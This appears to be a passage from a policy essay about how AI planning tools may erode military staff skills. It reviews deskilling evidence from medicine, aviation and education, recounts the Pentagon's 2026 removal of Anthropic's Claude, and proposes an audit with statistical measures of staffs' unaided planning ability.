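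Another objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, although both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. But adenomas per examination did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, although chance could explain it. Advanced adenomas were so rare, at about 0.06 per examination, that the study could easily have missed a fall of a third.

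The journal printed several replies to the study, including a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Three of the original researchers answered that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the tool, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it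 was removed. The shares for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The doctors in the Polish study worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss confined to them.

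The Polish situation is closer to what a headquarters should worry about, because a staff in degraded mode (with its AI, network or data partly or wholly unavailable) was probably using the AI the day before. If the suggestion from Norway is right, a staff could plan well in a month-long exercise without AI and still plan badly on the first morning of a network failure.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study of 53 endoscopists over three years. On examinations without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, and the others neither improved nor got worse. This is only moderately reassuring, because three years of ordinary experience could hide some loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that examinations without AI found more large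 adenomas than those with AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It attributes this to the AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths. That would be a harm of using AI rather than a loss of unaided skill, but it is also a warning about simple measures. A headquarters that graded its planners on the number of viable plans could likewise miss a decline in the plans that matter most.

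*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. That study showed a fall in skill, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies showed none. All three concern a visual search in which the growth is either in the picture or not, whereas a planner often has to think of something that is not on the screen.

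### What the pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots managed.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to steer, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed an assigned altitude on 5. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

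The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All but one could still tune a radio beacon correctly. But seven missed the point where a pilot who can't land must climb away, six did not fly the published heading after it, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one completed the whole exercise without such an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble consulting the chart, working out where they were, and deciding what came next.

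The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. When the researchers secretly made the altimeter inaccurate, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning.

This split matters because planning is mostly thinking. Drawing map symbols and typing orders are the staff tasks closest to hand-flying, and software can take them over with little danger. Navigation and diagnosis resemble the harder part of a planner's work, keeping track of the operation, seeing what must happen next, and noticing when a report doesn't fit. In the river example, an officer might say that ninety minutes looks too long for the enemy reserve, then use the figure anyway without looking at the drone report. An officer could also recite all seven planning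 steps, as the pilots could tune the beacon, and still write a poor mission analysis.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same split in 1971, when they trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated. Casner's pilots, by contrast, flew regularly and had only stopped doing certain tasks themselves. Casner and colleagues could not say how much skill these pilots had lost, because they had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Findings on hand-flying also differ, since the Polish researchers cite a later aviation study as showing that automation had weakened manual skills.

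Attention may explain part of the result. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that skills survive when pilots actively follow what the computer is doing, but question how well people can keep their attention on a system that seldom fails.

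Practice also needs to be varied. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better on the three faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. A staff that runs the same exercise without AI every year may get good at that exercise but little else.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The experiments on learners are more worrying for junior officers, because doctors and airline captains had their skills before the AI arrived. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students ChatGPT while they practised maths. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, these students solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test without ChatGPT. Another group, whose version gave hints but held back the answers, solved 127 per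 cent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised alone.

An instructor who saw only the practice work would have thought both groups were doing very well. A staff college instructor who grades plans written with AI is in the same position.

The damage can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on 12 fraction problems with an AI before the researchers took it away. Without it, these participants solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. The researchers had excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could have passed this screening by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have been weaker from the start, so the researchers designed a second experiment to remove this problem.

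Other studies have found similar effects, with similar limits. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI were not significantly faster, understood the concepts less well, and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. A headquarters will want its officers to find errors in an AI planner's drafts, which is similar to finding errors in somebody else's code.

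None of these experiments shows a lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns against reading them that way and cites a 2024 study in which people benefited from AI help without any later decline. Some evidence also suggests that AI can help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on the quality of their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so the trainees may have differed in ability to begin with.

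The form of help may explain some of the disagreement. A box on a colonoscopy video shows the trainee where to look but leaves the trainee to examine the spot, whereas a chatbot that solves the equation leaves the student nothing to do. An AI planner that asked a captain what the plan assumes about the bridge would be closer to the maths tutor that gave hints, while a planner that returned three finished courses of action would be closer to the tutor that gave answers.

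### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines de-skilling as the gradual loss of a skill that a person once had. Each decision to let the machine do a task may be sensible, but the skill fades as these decisions accumulate. A junior officer who has always had an AI planner may never have acquired the skill, which would look different to a headquarters from losing it.

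| | A trained officer loses the skill | A junior officer never acquires it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | Looks normal | Looks normal, perhaps as good as a major's |
| Test without AI | Falls below the officer's own earlier score | Falls below what officers of that rank used to score |
| When others would notice | At the next test or network failure | Perhaps years later, when the officer must judge other people's estimates |
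| Likely remedy | Resuming practice | The original training, which takes years |

Suppose a staff college grades mission analyses written without AI on a 100-point scale. If a major scored 80 in 2023 and 65 in 2027, the college can see the decline. A captain with no earlier score who gets 50 in 2027 may just look inexperienced. The college would recognise the problem only if it knew that captains averaged 65 in 2023. After a few more years, 50 would be the normal score for a captain, and the instructors might have scored 50 themselves as captains.

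Loss of a skill is therefore easier to see, and probably easier to repair, than failure to learn it in the first place. Failure to learn is the greater danger for an army, especially one that is also cutting the junior posts where officers learn to write estimates.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s and brought it back in about 2015. This is mostly a case of students never acquiring a skill, rather than losing one, because those who graduated in between had not been taught it. The need for a backup was reason enough to restore the subject, even without a study showing that skill had declined.

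Star navigation was easier for the Navy to teach than planning would be for an army. It is a fixed procedure set out in textbooks, and an instructor can immediately check a student's answer against the satellite position. Nobody can check a course of action that way, and a few lessons will not teach a captain to notice important details of terrain, such as a bend in a river.

### What the staff colleges have measured

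The colleges have so far collected information mainly on how officers use AI. The surveys and usage data from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College's trial could not show whether students could still plan without the model. The artillery officer in that trial who readily used the model to plan logistics may have learned logistics faster that way, or he may have produced a good plan without learning how to make one. A test without the model would show which happened.

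In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) finds that training in operational art, the skill of turning strategic goals into coordinated military action, does not yet systematically develop competence with AI. He proposes planning exercises with simulations and compulsory periods of reflection to strengthen officers' independent judgement. His proposal is sensible, but an officer can become better at working with AI while becoming worse at working without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track the two skills separately and schedule regular work with the AI off, and staff colleges could do the same.

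### Could the freed time go to judgement?

The best argument against worrying about lost skill is that people should lose some skills. Kahn hopes that AI will handle technical detail and give officers more time for higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. She compares the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped the bombardier calculate when to release, with modern guidance kits that need only the target's coordinates. An air force that made its crews practise those calculations by hand would probably gain little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise contrasts the few studies of lost skill with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

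Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about the Polish doctors. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for small growths might use that attention to examine more of the bowel wall or judge which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and think it is dangerous only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They may be right, but the Polish study did not measure where the doctors' attention went.

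Casner's study of pilots is the best available test of the argument, and its results do not support it. One stated purpose of cockpit automation was to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. The pilots spent some of that time thinking about other things, and following the progress of the flight was what they did badly when the automation was off. They had stopped doing that thinking themselves. Their airlines did not cause the problem by cutting flying hours, because the pilots had flown more than 600 hours in the previous year.

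Officers' judgement may also suffer if they learn to spot a bad estimate by writing their own and a machine takes over that work. But they could learn this by seeing many machine estimates alongside what units then did in exercises, and nobody has compared the two ways of learning. Until somebody does, armies would do better to automate fuel arithmetic and formatting than problem statements and estimates of the enemy.

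If an AI planner saves even a few hours of a two-day planning effort, commanders could protect one of those hours for unaided practice. A chief of staff could have each planner use it to write a problem statement and an estimate of the enemy before opening the AI's draft.

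## Testing whether a staff can plan without AI

A headquarters that sets aside an hour for unaided practice still has to test whether the practice works. In early 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, which gave American commands an unplanned chance to learn how they would manage without AI. US Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American military operations in the Pacific, was one of the first two commands chosen for Thunderforge and relied heavily on Claude. The episode showed how hard it is for a large organisation to give up a model, but it produced no public evidence on whether the command's staff could plan without one, because the Pentagon responded by finding other models.

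### Indo-Pacific Command loses Claude

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, according to Fortune (2026), President Trump told every agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies.

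CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days to remove the products. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". It is unclear from the passage CBS quotes whether a staff working by hand would count as an alternative.

Indo-Pacific Command had spread AI throughout its headquarters more than a year earlier, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, had called it "probably one of the premier users" of such tools. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, spoke at a conference in Honolulu less than two weeks after Trump's order. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* reports that he asked what happens when a command concentrates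 on one model and suddenly loses it. He said the command had been planning since the previous September to become "model-neutral", meaning able to switch between models, and was "just going faster".

Stephenson also said the command wanted AI to check whether ships were ready to move into position and launch missiles. Someone has to work out whether each ship has the fuel to get there, where it will refuel and reload, and whether its launcher works. These questions affect one another, and he wanted chains of AI agents to handle them for many ships at once. This is the work of the running estimate, the part of a staff's knowledge that is hardest to rebuild quickly. He didn't say how the staff would do this work if no model were available.

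### How long the replacement took

Estimates of the time needed to replace Claude ran from minutes to 18 months, largely because they covered different tasks. A source close to the software company Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a new model is simple. Moving operations to it takes longer. In March, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected that just starting to move operations in Iran off Anthropic's products would take over a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

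Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* reports that people familiar with the dispute expected the military to go three months or longer without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and thought a full replacement could take a year or more. They said operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the models and check that the new models worked as the military expected. The longest estimate is from the head of a government contractor, who says in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

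The removal actually took a little over seven months. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Michael said that by 10 September about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and that everything in the Maven Smart System had moved months before. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account of Maven conflicts with Michael's. He had reason to present the change as painless, but some of the BBC's sources were contractors with interests of their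 own.

Some of the orders also changed. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them to stand by. The National Security Agency kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* quotes a former official as saying that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised what it had barred itself from using.

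The courts added to the uncertainty. In August a federal judge in California found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). An officer deciding in spring whether to relearn a task by hand could reasonably have guessed that the tool would be back by autumn. Some Pentagon staff delayed their replacement work, partly because they were still building automated tasks with Claude.

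### The fallback was another model

In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls asking what would have happened if the software had stopped working during an operation like the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. He said he wanted several companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". By September he was calling the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

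American units plan their communications in four layers (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) so that a unit whose radios are all jammed can still send a runner. Using several AI vendors gives a headquarters the equivalent of the upper layers, which protects it against a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a model that falls behind its rivals. It doesn't help much when the network that carries all the models fails, and the models may share errors, as those from different companies often do. The equivalent of the runner is a staff that can plan with a map and the reports, and Michael didn't mention one in his remarks about the switch.

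An official told Air Force Times that Pentagon staff were using Excel for some of the searches of large datasets that Claude had previously done. This is the clearest sign of people going back to manual work, but the official was not describing Indo-Pacific Command, and searching a dataset by hand is much easier than inventing a course of action.

Other officials were pushing the opposite way. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed official who refuses to look at any product his team hasn't put through AI at least once. He sensibly wants to make people learn a new skill, but his rule prevents his officers from bringing him a purely human option, even when that is the useful one.

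In the spring, the Pentagon had heavy users of its AI tools in five theatre commands try models from OpenAI and Google to see which best supported operations. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the models answered the same prompts differently. The Pentagon could easily have added a human baseline by having the same people first answer a few of the questions without any model. Heavy users would be a poor sample of the whole force, but they are the people most likely to have lost the habit of working unaided.

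### What existing exercises check

Armed forces already practise operating in degraded mode. In a command post exercise, a headquarters plans and runs a simulated battle while most of its troops stay in barracks. The organisers may jam a radio net or shut down the digital map, so the staff has to use paper maps and couriers. This is a good test of whether orders still reach the units below, but a much weaker test of planning, because the failure often comes after the staff has a plan, or at least a mission analysis. Cutting the outside link would also not disable an AI planner running on a server inside the command post.

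At the large American training centres, such as Fort Irwin and Fort Polk, a visiting brigade fights a resident opposing force while full-time observers follow its staff and discuss mistakes with them. The observers can tell when a plan is bad and often why. But the staff plans with whatever software the brigade brought, so the observers don't see how it would plan without that software.

Senior leaders use regular readiness reports to judge which units can fight. American reports rate a unit's personnel, equipment, equipment condition and training. A headquarters can therefore report high readiness if its posts are filled, its servers work and it has done well in an exercise, but none of these ratings separates its planners' ability from their software's.

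### Pacific Sentry and the joint score

An exercise called Pacific Sentry shows how this happens. Each year Indo-Pacific Command's headquarters and its component commands, which lead its forces from each service, fight a simulated enemy. Success helps the components get certified as ready for combat. In 2025 the command used online AI tools in the exercise for the first time. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the first half took place in early April and that the second half was to add Thunderforge, which runs simulations and assesses courses of action.

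Using the tools was reasonable, since the command meant to fight with them, but the score then measures the staff and the AI together. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and two components each score 80 with the AI, when the first component's staff would have scored 75 alone and the second's 55. Both would receive the same certificate, and their scores would not show that, without the AI, the first would still pass and the second would fall 15 points short.

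About nine months after the second half of Pacific Sentry, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Defense One doesn't identify the models that the components used in the exercise, so the certified combination of staff and tools may have included Claude. A certificate earned with one set of tools is weak evidence of how the same staff would perform with another set, and weaker evidence of how it would perform with none.

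### An audit, step by step

A separate audit would measure the staff alone. It could run as follows.

1. **Outsiders prepare the problem.** A few officers from another headquarters write an order from above and assemble a map, a list of units and a few hundred raw reports that no software has summarised. Deep in the reports they hide two or three facts that change the best plan, such as the early arrival of the bridging trucks.
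2. **They withdraw AI without notice.** On a morning that the staff did not choose, the outsiders switch off the AI planner, the chatbots and every machine-written summary for one planning team. The team keeps its ordinary maps, radios, spreadsheets and calculators, since nobody needs to know whether a major can still do long division. Another team keeps all its tools and handles real operations.
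3. **The staff plans against a clock.** Each planner spends the first half hour sketching an idea alone, and the team then has the rest of an eight-hour day. An observer records the time at which the team hands in each option, and gives no advice.
4. **The machine plans the same problem separately.** Operators from outside the staff give the AI planner the same package in fresh sessions, without the staff's ideas, and seal the results. They also fix the number of machine options in advance, at 30 for example, because a set of 300 will match more of the staff's ideas than a set of three.
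5. **Judges rate the plans without knowing who made them.** Judges from elsewhere sort the disguised plans by main idea and then rate them, as in the test suggested for Nellis. Here the software that corrects the arithmetic also records how much it changed, and the judges guess which plans came from the machine. If the pile holds equal numbers of each and a judge guesses right about half the time, the disguise has worked. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time has recognised the machine's style, and his ratings may partly reflect his opinion of machines.
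6. **The headquarters repeats the audit every year.** The problem changes, but the organisers mix 40 disguised plans from the previous year into the new pile. If the old judges passed 24 of them and the new judges pass only 16, the new judges are stricter, and the headquarters should allow for this before it concludes that its planners have got worse.

The best time for a first audit is before a headquarters adopts an AI planner. Most American commands have missed that moment, so their audits can measure only changes after the first score. A staff that had already lost half its skill before the first audit would look stable for years. Scores from headquarters that adopted the tools later, or from plans saved from old exercises, would give some idea of the staff's original skill.

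The first step includes hidden facts because a staff can produce several viable plans and still depend on somebody else's reading of the evidence. A planner who uses the trucks' early arrival has gone back to the reports, as the highest grade of independence requires. The organisers can count how many hidden facts appear in the staff's plans and how many in the machine's.

### Four measures

The audit needs more than one measure, because a staff can improve on any single one by getting worse at something else.

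| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first viable option | Time from receiving the order to handing in the first option that the judges later call viable | A staff that never produces one has no time to report, so the record should read "over eight hours" |
| Share viable | Viable options divided by all the options handed in | A staff can hand in one safe plan and score 100 per cent |
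| Number of distinct options | The number of different main ideas among the viable options | Judges may divide ideas more finely in one year than in the next |
| Share absent from the machine's set | Viable options whose main idea appears in none of the machine's options, divided by all viable options | It falls when the machine improves, even if the staff hasn't changed |

In the river example, suppose the staff receives its order at 06:00. At 08:10 it hands in a plan to attack through the town, which the judges later reject because it would put the whole brigade on one road under artillery fire. At 09:05 it hands in a viable plan to approach the bridge from the north, and at 10:30 a viable version with a later start. At 11:40 it hands in another viable plan, a feint in the town with the real crossing at the bend. Its last plan, a helicopter landing handed in at 13:00, is not viable because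 the division has too few aircraft.

The staff took three hours and five minutes to produce a first viable option. Three of its five options (60 per cent) are viable, and they contain two distinct ideas, since the two northern approaches count as one. If all 30 machine options attack the bridge, one of the staff's three viable options (33 per cent), the crossing at the bend, has a main idea that the machine lacked. A commander who looked only at the 60 per cent would miss that crossing, and finding ideas like it is the main reason for having the staff plan.

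The fourth measure needs the most care when comparing years. If it fell to zero the next year, the staff might have started to think like its software, or the software might have started to propose options that use bends in rivers. To tell which, the organisers can give the river problem to a different headquarters the following year and compare its options with the machine options they sealed the first time. If the new staff also adds nothing to that old set, better software can't be the reason.

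### How many plans it takes to see a decline

A single audit gives a rough answer. If the true share of viable plans is *p* and the staff produces *n* plans, about 95 per cent of results will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

of the true share. The same formula gives an approximate range around a result. With 10 viable plans out of 20, the square root is √(0.25 ÷ 20), or about 0.11, so the range is 50 per cent plus or minus 22 points. A better formula for small samples narrows it slightly, to about 30 to 70 per cent. With 50 viable plans out of 100, the range is about 40 to 60 per cent. The 48 per cent for human plans at Nellis is uncertain in the same way.

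Comparing two years is harder still, since both results are uncertain. A drop from 10 viable plans out of 20 in one year to 5 out of 20 in the next could be due to chance. The table shows how many plans a year the organisers would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in the share of viable plans from 50 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for a false alarm.

| Real share viable falls from 50 per cent to | Plans needed each year |
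|---|---|
| 40 per cent | About 390 |
| 30 per cent | About 95 |
| 20 per cent | About 40 |

These numbers assume that the plans are independent, but plans from one team share its mistakes. If each team writes five plans and the correlation between their results is 0.3, each plan provides only 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45 per cent, of the information of an independent one. A hundred such plans then provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the range around a result of 50 per cent widens to about 35 to 65 per cent.

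No single headquarters will write 390 plans a year without AI. Ten headquarters with ten planners each could produce 100 individual sketches in the first half hour of the audit. That would probably be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 30 per cent, provided planners in the same headquarters weren't too alike. Smaller declines would show only over several years. The results would describe the ten headquarters as a group, and a ranking based on a single year's scores would mostly reflect chance.

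Grading plans on a scale instead of passing or failing them makes a decline a little easier to detect. Suppose the average plan scores at the pass mark, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the average then drops by 10 points. The share of plans that pass would fall from 50 to about 25 per cent. Detecting this decline would take about 58 plans a year with pass or fail grades and about 36 with scores. However, the judges would have to agree on what a point means, which is harder than agreeing on whether a plan's fuel will last.

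A small audit can still detect a collapse. If none of the 20 plans is viable, the true share of viable plans is very unlikely to be above 14 per cent, because a staff at 14 per cent would fail 20 times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.86 to the twentieth power). A commander should act on that result at once. But if none of 20 viable human options contains an idea that the machine lacked, the staff might still supply such an idea in one of every eight or nine options, so it would be too early to stop asking the staff for them.

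### Cost, rehearsal and "train as you fight"

The simplest objection is that the audit takes too much staff time. If nine planners spend eight hours each on it, three judges spend a day, two operators spend a day running the machine, and two officers spend a week preparing the problem, the audit takes 192 working hours. If ten headquarters take the same problem on the same day, they share the preparation and the machine's options, and each spends about 106 hours. The planners' own planning accounts for 72 of those hours, and they need that practice anyway. The total is small for a headquarters of several hundred people, but the time is harder to spare during a war, and a command processing a thousand targets a day will postpone the audit.

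A shorter version could run every month. During the hour of unaided practice on a real plan, each planner would sketch one concept in addition to writing the problem statement and estimate, and the staff would keep the papers for judges to rate later. The test would no longer be a surprise or cover a full day's work, but a cell of nine would produce about a hundred sketches in a year.

Critics could also say that staffs would rehearse for the audit. That is partly its purpose, since rehearsing gives them practice in planning without AI. But they may prepare only for what they expect the audit to cover, like the airline pilots who rehearsed a few familiar instrument failures and did no better on others. To reduce this risk, the organisers can vary the mission, the terrain and the type of failure. One year they might switch off everything, and another year they might leave the AI running on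 false reports to see who notices.

How a test's results affect commanders matters as much as the test's design. If a poor result counts against a commander's readiness rating, he will be tempted to keep his best planners on call or to overlook a chatbot on someone's phone. If the result has no consequences for him, he will send whoever is free. One compromise is to publish only pooled results for the first two or three years, while the organisers learn what score is typical, and to have outsiders pick the team from that day's duty list.

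Soldiers will make the strongest objection by citing the maxim "train as you fight". They will argue that the staff will go to war with AI, so a day without it is unrealistic and takes time from learning to use it well. The experience with Claude partly supports them. Most users seem to have switched from one model to another, often while the old one was still running, and a Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems throughout. Judging by that experience, a staff is more likely to have to use an unfamiliar model than to have no model at all.

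But the government did that to its own headquarters at a time it chose, with six months' notice and an exemption procedure. An enemy would not give notice. Richards and Arrington argue in War on the Rocks that any force preparing to fight an equal should expect its data to get worse in war, and that a staff which has lost the habit of planning without machines may be unable to do so when the network fails. For a staff that expects this, a day of training without AI is realistic preparation for war. The audit also measures whether a staff can write an option the AI didn't, which it needs to be able to do even when the AI is working perfectly.

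The objection does justify adding a second test, in which the organisers replace the staff's usual model overnight with a different one. Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias early in the switch from Claude, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. The organisers could plant ten errors, such as a march time that is an hour too long, in a draft from each model and count how many the staff finds. If a staff found eight with its usual model and four with the new one, the officers had probably learned the usual model's typical errors rather than how to check a plan. With ten errors that difference could easily be chance, so this test also needs several headquarters.

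The pilot headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose would be a good place to try both tests, because it could run its first audit before it removed any planners. If audits over several years showed that its staff seldom had a viable idea that the AI lacked, the Pentagon would have a reason to use those planners elsewhere. If the staff often had such ideas, the Pentagon would know which posts to keep.
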